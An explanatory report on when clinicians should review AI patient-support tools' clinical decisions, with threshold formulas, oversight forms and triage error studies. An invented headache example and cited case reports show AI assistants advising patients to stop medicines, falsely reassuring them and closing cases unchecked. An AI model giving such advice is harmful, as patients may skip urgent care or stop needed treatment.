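# Human review of clinical decisions in AI tools that answer patients

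## What do AI patient-support tools do, and where do they make clinical decisions?

An AI patient-support tool is software that answers patients, asks them questions, advises them or acts for them, either directly or through a clinician who approves its output. Many of these tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to generate replies, while others follow fixed rules. Both kinds now do work that receptionists, nurses and doctors used to do, such as explaining a test result, asking about symptoms, phoning a patient after an operation or renewing a prescription.

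Human review here means that a clinician checks the tool's output. Without any review, patients would act on the tool's mistakes, but checking every output would take up much of the time the tools save. It therefore makes more sense to consider review for each step than for a tool as a whole. A step is a clinical decision point if the tool's output there can change what care a patient seeks, receives, alters or stops.

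### The kinds of tool

General chatbots have the widest reach. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, by OpenAI's own count, as reported in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health Feature for All US Adults*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a health mode for the chatbot in January, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) extended it to US adults in July. Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data, which the chatbot draws on when it answers. OpenAI stressed at the January launch that the health mode is not meant to diagnose or treat, according to Bizcommunity's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Health for medical and wellness use*. But recognising when symptoms may need urgent attention is a clinical judgement, and OpenAI says the model behind the free version has become better at it, IBTimes Australia reports.

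Symptom checkers have a narrower scope. Ada, an app from the Berlin company Ada Health, asks structured questions about one complaint, then lists possible causes and suggests how soon to seek care.

History-taking agents interview patients before a visit about their symptoms and past illnesses, as a doctor would before making any decisions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's agent AMIE with 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice, up to five days before their urgent care appointments. AMIE questioned each patient by text, summarised the account so that the patient could correct it, and offered possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The treating clinician received the transcript and a summary.

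Other tools write on a clinician's behalf. Epic, a large US vendor of electronic health records, offers a function that drafts replies to messages patients send through the clinic's secure website or app, called a portal. The clinician can edit the draft, send it or discard it.

Some AI tools phone patients to follow up after treatment. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes Dora, an automated caller that typically rings three to four weeks after routine cataract surgery. The version used in England's health service asks about redness, pain, visual problems, flashing lights and floaters. A fixed algorithm then turns the answers into a "Pass" or "Fail" recommendation, which goes to a clinician for review.

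Prescription-renewal services go furthest in making clinical decisions, because they act as well as advise. In a Utah state pilot, software from Doctronic questions the patient and can itself authorise the renewal.

### How many people use them, and what the public accepts

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year. In a larger poll in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% now do so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Most users want quick answers, but 19% of those in the first poll gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

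Much health-related chatbot use involves clinical decisions. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 25% of adults say they use chatbots to figure out the cause of symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A KFF survey put the second figure at 16%.

Of the people who asked AI about physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Young adults were less likely to follow up. Among people aged 18 to 29, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had used it without following up, so more than half of the young users did not follow up.

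The public's stated preferences are much more cautious than this behaviour. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June about eight tasks for its October report, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026). Only 3% would let AI make a diagnosis on its own, 47% would accept it if a human did a final review, and 41% did not want AI involved at all. For prescription refills the shares were 17%, 53% and 21%, and for scheduling they were 29%, 44% and 18%. Human review was the most popular option for every task except insurance claims, where the largest group wanted no AI.

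A quarter of adults look to chatbots for the cause of their symptoms, but when asked about care from a provider, 3% would accept an AI diagnosis without review. Plenty of people who search privately presumably treat a chatbot's suggestion as something to check, though the follow-up figures suggest that many never check it with a clinician.

### One headache, step by step

In this invented example, a 36-year-old woman who has had a new headache for two days writes to her clinic's AI assistant, which can answer questions, book visits and handle prescriptions. She takes a combined contraceptive pill, started an antidepressant three weeks ago, and has a routine appointment on Thursday. The table shows their conversation, in which the assistant does everything itself.

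| What the tool does | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| Confirms her identity and finds her record | Administrative |
| Asks when the pain began, how fast it built up and what else she has noticed | Informational, if a clinician will see the answers |
| Explains in general terms what a migraine is | Informational |
| Tells her that the headache can wait until Thursday | Clinical decision point: judging urgency |
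| Suggests that she probably has a tension headache | Clinical decision point: naming a likely cause |
| Recommends ibuprofen | Clinical decision point: advising on treatment |
| Tells her to stop the antidepressant, since headache is a known side effect | Clinical decision point: changing or stopping a medicine |
| Adds that headaches like hers are common and rarely serious | Clinical decision point: reassuring |
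| Marks the conversation as resolved, with no follow-up | Clinical decision point: closing the case |

Judging urgency depends on details that a patient may not volunteer. "Bad headache" can describe a tension headache or a bleed around the brain, and pain that reached full force within a minute points towards the bleed. A tool's questions are merely informational only if somebody with clinical training will read the answers and can ask what the tool left out. If the tool goes straight on to advice, the questions it didn't ask also affect the decision. Tanatarova (2026) uses the same example in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, explaining that a chatbot cannot determine from the words "bad headache" what they mean for that person. Some people still rely on chatbots to judge urgency. A Texas woman in AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) says of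 ChatGPT, "It'll let me know if something's serious or not," and she typically consults it before scheduling an appointment.

Advice about medicines is easier to recognise as clinical, but a chatbot can still give it in the middle of a conversation about something else. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites case reports in which chatbots' outputs encouraged users to taper psychiatric medicines abruptly, which may increase the risk of withdrawal or relapse. A physician whom Tanatarova interviewed says people should never use AI to change, stop or double up on a medicine without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor.

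Reassurance in practice keeps the patient at home, though it looks harmless because it contains no instruction. A Florida man who suffered a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to Tanatarova, he alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him.

Closing the case can be even harder to spot because it may produce no text. A clinician could check every message the assistant sent and still not see that the clinic had stopped paying attention to the patient's headache.

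Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, place the functions of consumer health models on a continuum of risk. General education and preparing for a visit are at the low end, and medication advice, diagnostic interpretation and guidance on when to seek more urgent care are towards the high end. They add that a single session may span several points on the continuum, and that the same function can carry different risks for different patients. The headache conversation spans several points within a few minutes. A service that classed the whole assistant as "informational" would therefore misclassify six of the conversation's nine steps, and a mistake does more harm at some of those six than at others.

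### Clinical decisions inside administrative requests

Suppose the same woman never mentions the headache as a problem. She asks for more of her contraceptive pill and wants to move Thursday's appointment to next month.

Renewing a prescription requires a clinical decision, although patients ask for renewals in the same words as refills and both sound like administrative work. In US usage, a refill is a further supply under a prescription that a clinician has already authorised, so passing the order to the pharmacy involves no new decision. A renewal is needed when that authorisation has run out, and someone has to decide whether the patient should keep taking the drug. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) groups refills with scheduling as behind-the-scenes administrative activities, which is reasonable for many refills. The respondents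 seem to see them in much the same way: 81% want to know if AI helps make a diagnosis, against 64% for refills and 56% for scheduling.

If zigzag lights or a blind spot came before the headache, she may have migraine with aura. Prescribing guidance advises against combined pills for women with this condition because the pills raise their risk of stroke, so renewing hers would then be a bad treatment decision. Moving the appointment is also a clinical decision, because it means judging that nothing Thursday's visit might have caught is urgent enough to need attention before next month.

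Routine follow-up also involves clinical decisions, such as when a patient should stop taking eye drops. The 2021 proposal for testing Dora, *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, lists this among the questions patients would be able to ask during the call, along with when to drive and when to swim.

A workable test for whether a request needs a clinical decision is whether the right response depends on the patient's health. By this test, changing a postal address is always administrative, but renewing a prescription or postponing an appointment often requires a clinical decision. A service that selects requests for review by the menu item the patient clicked will therefore miss some clinical decisions.

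### Forms of oversight, from strongest to weakest

Services can involve a clinician more or less closely in checking the tool's output. The arrangements below are ordered by how good a chance the clinician has of stopping an error before the patient acts on it.

1. Prior review: a clinician examines the individual output before it reaches the patient or takes effect. Drafted portal replies work this way.
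2. Live supervision with power to interrupt: a clinician watches the exchange as it happens. The patient may read a wrong sentence, but the supervisor can step in at once.
3. Escalation of selected cases: the tool hands some cases to a human and completes the rest alone.
4. Retrospective review of every case: a clinician examines all the outputs, but only after they have taken effect.
5. Sampling: a clinician examines some of the outputs afterwards. This can reveal that a tool is going wrong in general, but it does nothing for most of the individual patients.
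6. None: the patient and the tool are on their own, as with a chatbot at home.

The middle of this ranking is debatable because escalation protects only the patients whom the tool, or the rules around it, pick out. A clinician who reads every case within the hour might catch a dangerous message about a headache that an escalation rule had let through, but reading it the next week would probably be too late. The ranking also considers only the clinician's opportunity to intervene, so a hurried clinician who approves drafts without reading them ranks highest but adds very little protection.

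Real services often combine several forms. In Brodeur and colleagues' study of AMIE, a physician followed each chat over a shared screen and had instructions to interrupt if the patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or others, became significantly distressed by the interaction, or asked to stop, or if the conversation risked causing clinical harm. The same physician then spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. The study admitted only patients whom the clinic's triage staff had already judged not to need emergency care, so humans made the first decision about urgency.

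A clinic can also change the form of oversight without changing the software. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, a Dutch study of Dora, reports that the system correctly identified 36 patients, 41.4% of the group, as having "no clinical concerns" one week after surgery. It suggests that about four in ten patients could therefore avoid a clinician's callback. A clinic that used to review every report would move from prior review to escalation if it followed that suggestion and let the "no concerns" cases close automatically.

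### How to describe a tool's mistakes

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the patient needs, such as telling a woman with a bleed to wait until Thursday. Over-triage is advising more urgent care than the patient needs, such as sending a woman with a tension headache to an emergency department, where she spends the night and takes up a place in the queue.

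Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of cases needing no action that it leaves unflagged. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* cites a multicentre evaluation by Meinert and colleagues, in which Dora had 94% sensitivity and 86% specificity for identifying patients who needed further management.

At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients called needed further care (an assumed figure), Dora would flag 94 of them and miss 6. It would also flag 126 of the 900 patients who didn't need further care. Clinicians would then have 220 flagged patients to review, fewer than half of whom needed further care. If the clinic closed unflagged cases without review, no clinician would check the other 780 patients, including the 6 Dora missed.

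A stricter rule for passing would usually catch some of the 6, but it would also cause more false alarms and take more clinician time. Neither percentage measures how ill the missed patients are. When sensitivity is calculated, a missed patient with mild inflammation counts the same as one with an infection that could destroy the eye.

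## Why does the same error cost more at one decision than at another?

Suppose the assistant in the headache example makes three errors. It tells the woman that migraines always affect one side of the head, doubles the dose of her antidepressant, and tells her to wait until Thursday even though she has a bleed around the brain.

The mistake about migraines probably changes nothing she does. The doubled dose could make her ill, but a pharmacist may query it, and if nobody does, she will probably notice side effects and can go back to the old dose. The bleed could kill or disable her within hours. No clinician is due to see her before Thursday, and the advice has removed her reason to call one.

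### What makes an error expensive

The three mistakes differ in how severe the harm is, whether the patient can recover from it, how long the mistake goes unnoticed, and whether a later check would catch it. When the dangerous condition is more common, "wait until Thursday" will be a mistake more often, but a missed bleed will be no worse.

Some evaluations of medical AI now grade harm separately from correctness. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) allows a decision to be scored as clinically unacceptable but not harmful. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), clinicians reviewed answers that chatbots gave after researchers planted false information in the case. The clinicians put 38.2% of the answers in the worst category and judged another 46.1% wrong but with low or moderate potential for harm. Because of the planted information, these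 rates don't describe ordinary use.

The setting also matters. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, written for intensive care, ranks tasks by the consequences of an error and whether the decision can be reversed. It notes that the same output may be appropriate in one setting and unacceptable in another. A doctor reads "Probably a tension headache" as a suggestion, but a patient may take it as the answer. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots that summarise patients' questionnaire results. Showing the results to patients is generally riskier than showing them to clinicians, because patients may misread them or overreact, while clinicians can interpret them in a broader context.

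### How likely must the danger be before acting?

In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how sure a doctor should be that a patient has a disease before treating it. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes that the same reasoning applies to other decisions, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care.

Let p be the probability that the patient has the dangerous condition. C_miss is the harm from a missed case, meaning how much worse off an ill patient is without action than with it. C_over is the harm from needless action, meaning how much worse off a well patient is with action than without it.

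- Acting is a mistake if the patient is well, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over.
- Not acting is a mistake if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_miss.

Acting is better when p × C_miss exceeds (1 − p) × C_over. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_over + C_miss) > C_over, so the rule is to act when

p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as needless action, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Suppose 100 women each have a 1% chance of a bleed. Sending them all to hospital causes, on average, 99 needless visits, or 99 units of harm. Sending none of them causes, on average, one miss, which is also 99 units of harm.

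The threshold for treatment varies widely with the harm a wrong decision could do. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that clinicians may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

Even for one common problem, doctors disagree about how many needless referrals are acceptable per case. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, surveyed 313 Dutch GPs about acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. For patients without typical symptoms, about 70% of the GPs would accept a 0.1% to 1% risk of missing it. Three quarters would accept at most 50 needless referrals per case, but only about a quarter gave the most common answer, 10 to 25.

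*Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* gives figures for chest pain in urgent primary care. GPs urgently referred 157 patients, of whom 26 had a major cardiac event within six weeks. Of the roughly 500 patients they didn't refer, 6 had one. Referring everybody would have meant about 84 more needless referrals for each extra case found. Assuming that referral would have prevented the harm in all six, this would be barely worth doing if a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless referral, and not worth doing if it is 50 times as bad. Better data on these patients wouldn't settle which ratio is right. Harskamp and colleagues say that science can't settle this, and they want people outside medicine to join the discussion.

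### When is it worth having a clinician check first?

Pauker and Kassirer later added a third option, testing before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the upper one. Between them, a test is worth its risks because the result could change the decision.

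Prior review works like such a test. It provides a clinician's opinion, at a price in time and sometimes in harm. For a given kind of output, it pays when

e × s × H > c + d + r.

- e is the chance that the output contains a harmful error.
- s is the chance that the reviewer catches it.
- H is the harm averted by catching it, leaving out whatever a later check would have prevented anyway.
- c is the cost of the review.
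- d is the expected harm of the delay.
- r is the harm reviewers add, for example by changing a right answer to a wrong one.

All inputs in the table below are invented for illustration. One unit of cost is one minute of a clinician's time. A needless emergency visit costs 60 units, a missed emergency costs 99 times as much (5,940), and the reviewer catches 60% of each kind of error.

| Output | e | H | Saving (e × s × H) | Cost (c + d + r) | Does review pay? |
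|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a migraine is | 0.2% | 100 | 0.12 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 | No |
| "You can stay at home" | 0.2% | 5,940 | 7.1 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | Yes |
| Changing a dose | 2% | 600 | 7.2 | 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 | Yes |
| "Go to the emergency department now" | 90% | 60 | 32.4 | 3 + 50 + 30 = 83 | No |

The migraine explanation and the advice to stay at home are each wrong in one case out of 500 here. Only the advice is worth reviewing, because a missed emergency does much more harm than a wrong explanation. A service that knew only its error rates couldn't tell which of the two to review.

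The dose change shows the effect of a later check. A wrong dose would do 1,200 units of harm, but the example assumes that the pharmacist catches half of such errors, which leaves 600 for the reviewer to avert. If the pharmacist caught 80%, H would fall to 240 and the saving to 2.9, which is less than the cost of 4. The pharmacist can only catch errors that are visible on a prescription, such as a doubled dose, and would miss wrong advice to stop taking a medicine because it produces no prescription.

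Reviewing harmless outputs may also make the other reviews worse. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark for medical AI, describes continuous case-by-case oversight as "neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable". A clinician who has just approved 200 explanations of migraine is probably less alert when the dangerous reassurance comes up for review. If so, s falls as the number of reviews rises.

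According to Brodeur and colleagues, a physician must rate every reply from Alan Health's chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, whatever the reply is about. Hippocratic AI limits its agents to low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis and has them hand over to nurses, which keeps H small. *Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025) recommends making human oversight proportionate to the potential harm, since checking every output is not always practical or necessary. That generally fits the formula, but H is only one of its six terms, and for urgent advice the delay can matter more.

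### Why "go now" shouldn't wait and "stay at home" may have to

In the table, nine in ten of the people told to go to the emergency department don't need to, so a reviewer would catch plenty of errors. Review still does more harm than good, mainly because of the delay. The example assumes that waiting for a reviewer does 500 units of harm to a patient with a real emergency and none to anybody else. One in ten of the people told to go has an emergency, so the delay does an average of 50 units of harm per person. Only one in 500 of those told to stay at home has an emergency, so the average for them is 1 unit.

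Reviewers' own mistakes are also more dangerous here. Wrongly holding back 5% of real emergencies would add about 30 units of harm per message, while needlessly sending one in 60 stay-at-home patients to hospital would add 1.

The harm from an error also depends on whether someone can catch it afterwards. If the tool wrongly sends a woman to hospital, she sees a triage nurse and then a doctor, who can examine her and send her home. If it wrongly tells her to stay at home, nobody examines her, and the only remaining check is her own judgement of symptoms the tool has just told her not to worry about.

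Existing practice also favours caution. Xie and colleagues propose that signs of acute risk, such as cardiac symptoms or suicidal thoughts, should trigger immediate escalation instead of the routine process for assessing AI advice. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the American College of Surgeons has suggested that 5% under-triage is acceptable for trauma patients, but 25–35% over-triage. Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom worked for symptom-checker companies, argue that remote tools should lean towards caution because they can't examine the patient and often lack the medical history.

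*Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It simulates a system that ranks patients in a busy outpatient department, and it recommends that a senior nurse confirm every "critical" and "high" rating before the patient joins the queue. This makes more sense in a hospital than at home, because the nurse is nearby, so the delay is short, and because moving one patient forward moves others back. But the rule wouldn't catch the simulation's one missed critical case, which the system had rated "medium". For such patients, the proposal relies on other safeguards, including reassessing anyone who has waited too long.

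A service can also send the urgent message at once and check it afterwards. If a nurse phones while the patient is getting ready to leave, the call can still prevent some needless visits without delaying anyone.

### Does over-triage change the answer?

The penalty of 60 units for a needless visit may be far too low for someone without insurance, and it doesn't include the effect on other patients waiting to be seen.

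Crowding harms other patients. Ahmed, Aqeel and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding*, reviewed 13 observational studies and found that crowding consistently delayed pain relief, antibiotics and stroke assessment. The evidence on deaths is mixed. In *Emergency department crowding and mortality in 14 Swedish emergency departments*, patients arriving at the most crowded times had about the same adjusted risk of dying within 30 days as those arriving at quieter times (hazard ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.05).

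It is also unclear how much of the crowding comes from people who didn't need to be there. *Association between boarding in the emergency department and in-hospital mortality* reports that early studies attributed crowding to unnecessary visits, but that more recent ones identify the most important cause as boarding, where admitted patients stay in the emergency department because no ward bed is free. A chatbot that sent fewer people to the emergency department would do little to reduce boarding.

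Over-triage can also injure people through needless tests and treatments. An analysis by Kline and colleagues, cited in *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, suggests that missing 2% of acute coronary syndromes might be acceptable when the risks of further testing are considered, whereas emergency physicians in a survey tolerated missing less than 1%. Over-triage also wastes staff time and money and reduces local ambulance cover, according to *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*.

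False alarms could cancel the benefit of a more cautious tool if they lead users to ignore its advice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, and warns that this may erode users' trust. As an invented example, suppose one tool flags 95% of emergencies and 90% of its users follow the advice, so 86% of emergencies reach hospital. A more cautious tool flags 99%, but raises so many false alarms that only 80% of users follow its advice, and the share reaching hospital falls to 79%. Nguyen and colleagues found little evidence on how many people follow triage advice from any source.

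This is a good reason to raise the threshold. If a needless visit is three times as bad as first assumed, and a miss is just as bad as assumed, the 1% threshold becomes 3 / (3 + 99), or about 3%. The tool should then tell fewer people to go. But this isn't a reason to hold the message for review when the tool does tell someone to go.

The case for holding "go now" advice for review is stronger when the tool sends people in only as a precaution. With the table's original inputs, reviewing "go now" is worthwhile when the patient's chance of an emergency is below about 4%, because few of the people kept waiting are then seriously ill. Reviewing "stay at home" is worthwhile above about 0.13%. Between those figures, a quick review by a clinician is worthwhile whichever advice the tool was about to give. This range resembles the middle band in Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper.

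It is hard to know which patients belong in that band. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*) asked language models how likely it was that patients in written cases needed emergency care. The models ranked the patients well, but most of their probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a patient's real chance could be much higher than the 3% a model gives. Sending the message and phoning afterwards is safer than relying on the estimate.

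### How published risk tiers compare

Several authors have sorted medical uses of AI into tiers. The simplest scheme is for patients. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, sorts questions by traffic light in Harvard Health's *AI in health care*:

- Green questions are safe to ask without consulting a clinician. They include "What is hypertension?", requests for a menu that avoids lactose, and help with understanding a doctor's note or preparing for a visit.
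- Yellow questions need caution. New symptoms belong here, and Rodman advises exploring them with a chatbot only as a first step before talking to a health professional.
- Red questions are best avoided. They concern treatment, such as "Should I take this medication?"

Green and red questions fit the table well, since review isn't worthwhile for general information (green) but is for a dose change (red). Yellow questions can lead to either "go now" or "stay at home", because the patient chooses the question without knowing the answer. But Rodman's condition for yellow questions separates the two answers fairly clearly, since a patient who follows "go now" will soon talk to a health professional anyway, while one who follows "stay at home" has to make a separate effort to consult one.

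Schemes for clinicians and developers sort AI uses by task instead. *From Algorithm to Bedside* puts drafting patient-education material in its green zone and drafting messages to patients in its yellow zone, where human review is mandatory. Unsupervised patient triage and autonomous prescribing are in the red zone, to be avoided without formal evidence and governance. Mandatory review is stricter than the formula would require for a message about parking, but about right for a message that reassures a patient.

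*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* uses four levels, from R0 for administrative work to R3 for direct or time-critical action. The survey puts patient-facing information at R1, on the basis that errors there don't directly drive clinical decisions, but the headache conversation shows how quickly a tool can leave that level. The top level groups tasks by how immediate the harm would be, so a service that added more prior review at each level would review most heavily where delay is most dangerous for patients.

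### Can one scale hold all these harms?

The table adds up deaths, side effects, hospital bills and minutes of a doctor's time as if they were the same kind of thing. Many people will find that objectionable, and critics raised the problem soon after Pauker and Kassirer published. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, argue that this problem is the main reason few clinicians use the threshold.

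They respond by reversing the calculation. The clinician starts from the probability, p, and works out how many times as bad failing to treat would have to be as treating needlessly to justify treatment, rather than putting a value on every harm to find the threshold. That ratio is (1 − p) / p. In their example, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. The ratio is 0.94 / 0.06, or about 16, so antibiotics are justified only if failing to treat her is at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly.

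The clinician can then ask that question about each kind of harm separately. Nixon and colleagues judge that not treating would probably harm her health more than treating, but not 16 times more. They think needless treatment is the worse mistake in terms of money and antibiotic resistance. All three judgments favour waiting, so the clinician doesn't need to put a dollar value on antibiotic resistance.

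For a headache with a 2% chance of a bleed, the ratio is 49. Missing a bleed is surely more than 49 times as bad for the woman's health as an unnecessary evening in hospital. If she has no insurance, the expense may be a reason to stay home, and the method can't determine whether it should outweigh the risk to her health. But she and her doctor can use the method to see what they disagree about. Researchers can also record these harms separately, as *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) does for clinical harm, patients' time and extra expense.

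Patients may also weigh the same harms differently. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) add a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. In their model, doubling that weight doubles the threshold. They also warn that an outcome is counted twice if it is both what treatment should prevent and part of the definition of the disease.

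This reply works best when a doctor and a patient can talk. Software that answers thousands of people has to set a threshold without discussing it with each of them, and its decisions will imply a cost ratio even if nobody chose one. Yamin and colleagues worked out the ratios implied by language models' triage decisions by comparing each decision with the model's own estimate of the risk. The ratios varied widely between models, and even between settings of the same model. The researchers say there is "no universally correct utility function", since a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different trade-offs.

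Telling the model which cost ratio to use helps, but not reliably. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, the more capable models generally shifted their decisions in the right direction, though some shifted less than the instruction called for. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tried three wordings on each of four older models, using records from a diabetes dataset. Only 2 of the 12 combinations responded correctly to both the direction and the size of the costs. A clinic that wants a ratio of 99 to 1 therefore can't rely on stating it in the instructions. Yamin and colleagues suggest using a sample of cases that local clinicians have already reviewed to find the cut-off that produces the intended trade-off with that model.

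## How often do AI answers about symptoms and treatment go wrong?

The error rates in the earlier table were invented. Measured rates vary widely. In one test of ChatGPT Health, under-triage ranged from 0% for a stroke to 88% for an asthma attack. The rate also depends on who describes the symptoms, because somebody at home may not know which details matter and so may leave out some that a doctor writing a test case would include.

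### How ordinary people fared with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared these two situations in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that a person might face at home, including gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a bleed around the brain. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two scenarios. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The level of care counted as right if it matched the three doctors' unanimous answer, and the conditions if at least one was on a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

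The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario and asked the same questions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

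The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users but was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhat under half of the control responses did so. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

These percentages overstate the rate of dangerous mistakes. A participant who chose an ambulance when the emergency department would have been enough counted as wrong, just like one who chose to stay at home with a bleed. The participants also weren't ill, and a person in real pain might describe it better than someone working from a script, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the percentages because every group faced the same scenarios under the same rules. In that comparison, the chatbots gave people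 no advantage over searching the web.

### Where the right answer got lost

Part of the gap arose during the conversation. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its chats with participants. The rest arose when participants wrote down their answers, because about half of those whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left it out.

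The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct, and participants had little to help them choose. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully say. The models made errors too. One gave a British user part of an American phone number and then recommended Australia's emergency line.

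In two conversations that closely resemble the headache example, participants given the scenario about a bleed around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the pain had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail matters a great deal, but a severe headache with a stiff neck is already a warning sign of meningitis, so the model had enough information to recommend emergency care in both conversations. It could also have asked how quickly the pain began.

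Exam scores would not have predicted how well people did when using the models. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions from a medical licensing benchmark, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios, and the models usually passed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

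### ChatGPT Health and the two emergencies

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer product, ChatGPT Health, within days of its announcement in January. At the time, the product ran on a small model from the GPT-5 family.

The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions each. One version gave only the symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no transport. They ran each version with 16 combinations of these factors, which produced 960 answers. Three physicians had decided beforehand how urgent each case was. In half of the cases they accepted only one level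 of urgency, and the table shows the results for those.

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

The over-triage in the top row is fairly mild. ChatGPT Health mostly recommended a routine appointment and sent none of these patients to an emergency department. But the rate of over-triage depended heavily on whether the tool had test results, which few people have at home. In that row, 34% of its answers were over-triaged when it had test results, compared with 95% when it didn't.

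The 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies is much more alarming, because a missed emergency does much more harm than a needless visit. The figure comes from only two patients, each presented in 32 slightly different forms. One was a 36-year-old whose asthma attack had continued despite four uses of a rescue inhaler, and the other was a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the tool under-triaged the asthma patient 28 times and the patient with diabetes 5 times, or 33 of 64 in total.

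The researchers also ran four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Pooling all six emergencies lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates the share of real emergencies the tool would miss.

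Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the tool recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is developing. That may be right, but almost all the evidence for it comes from the asthma case.

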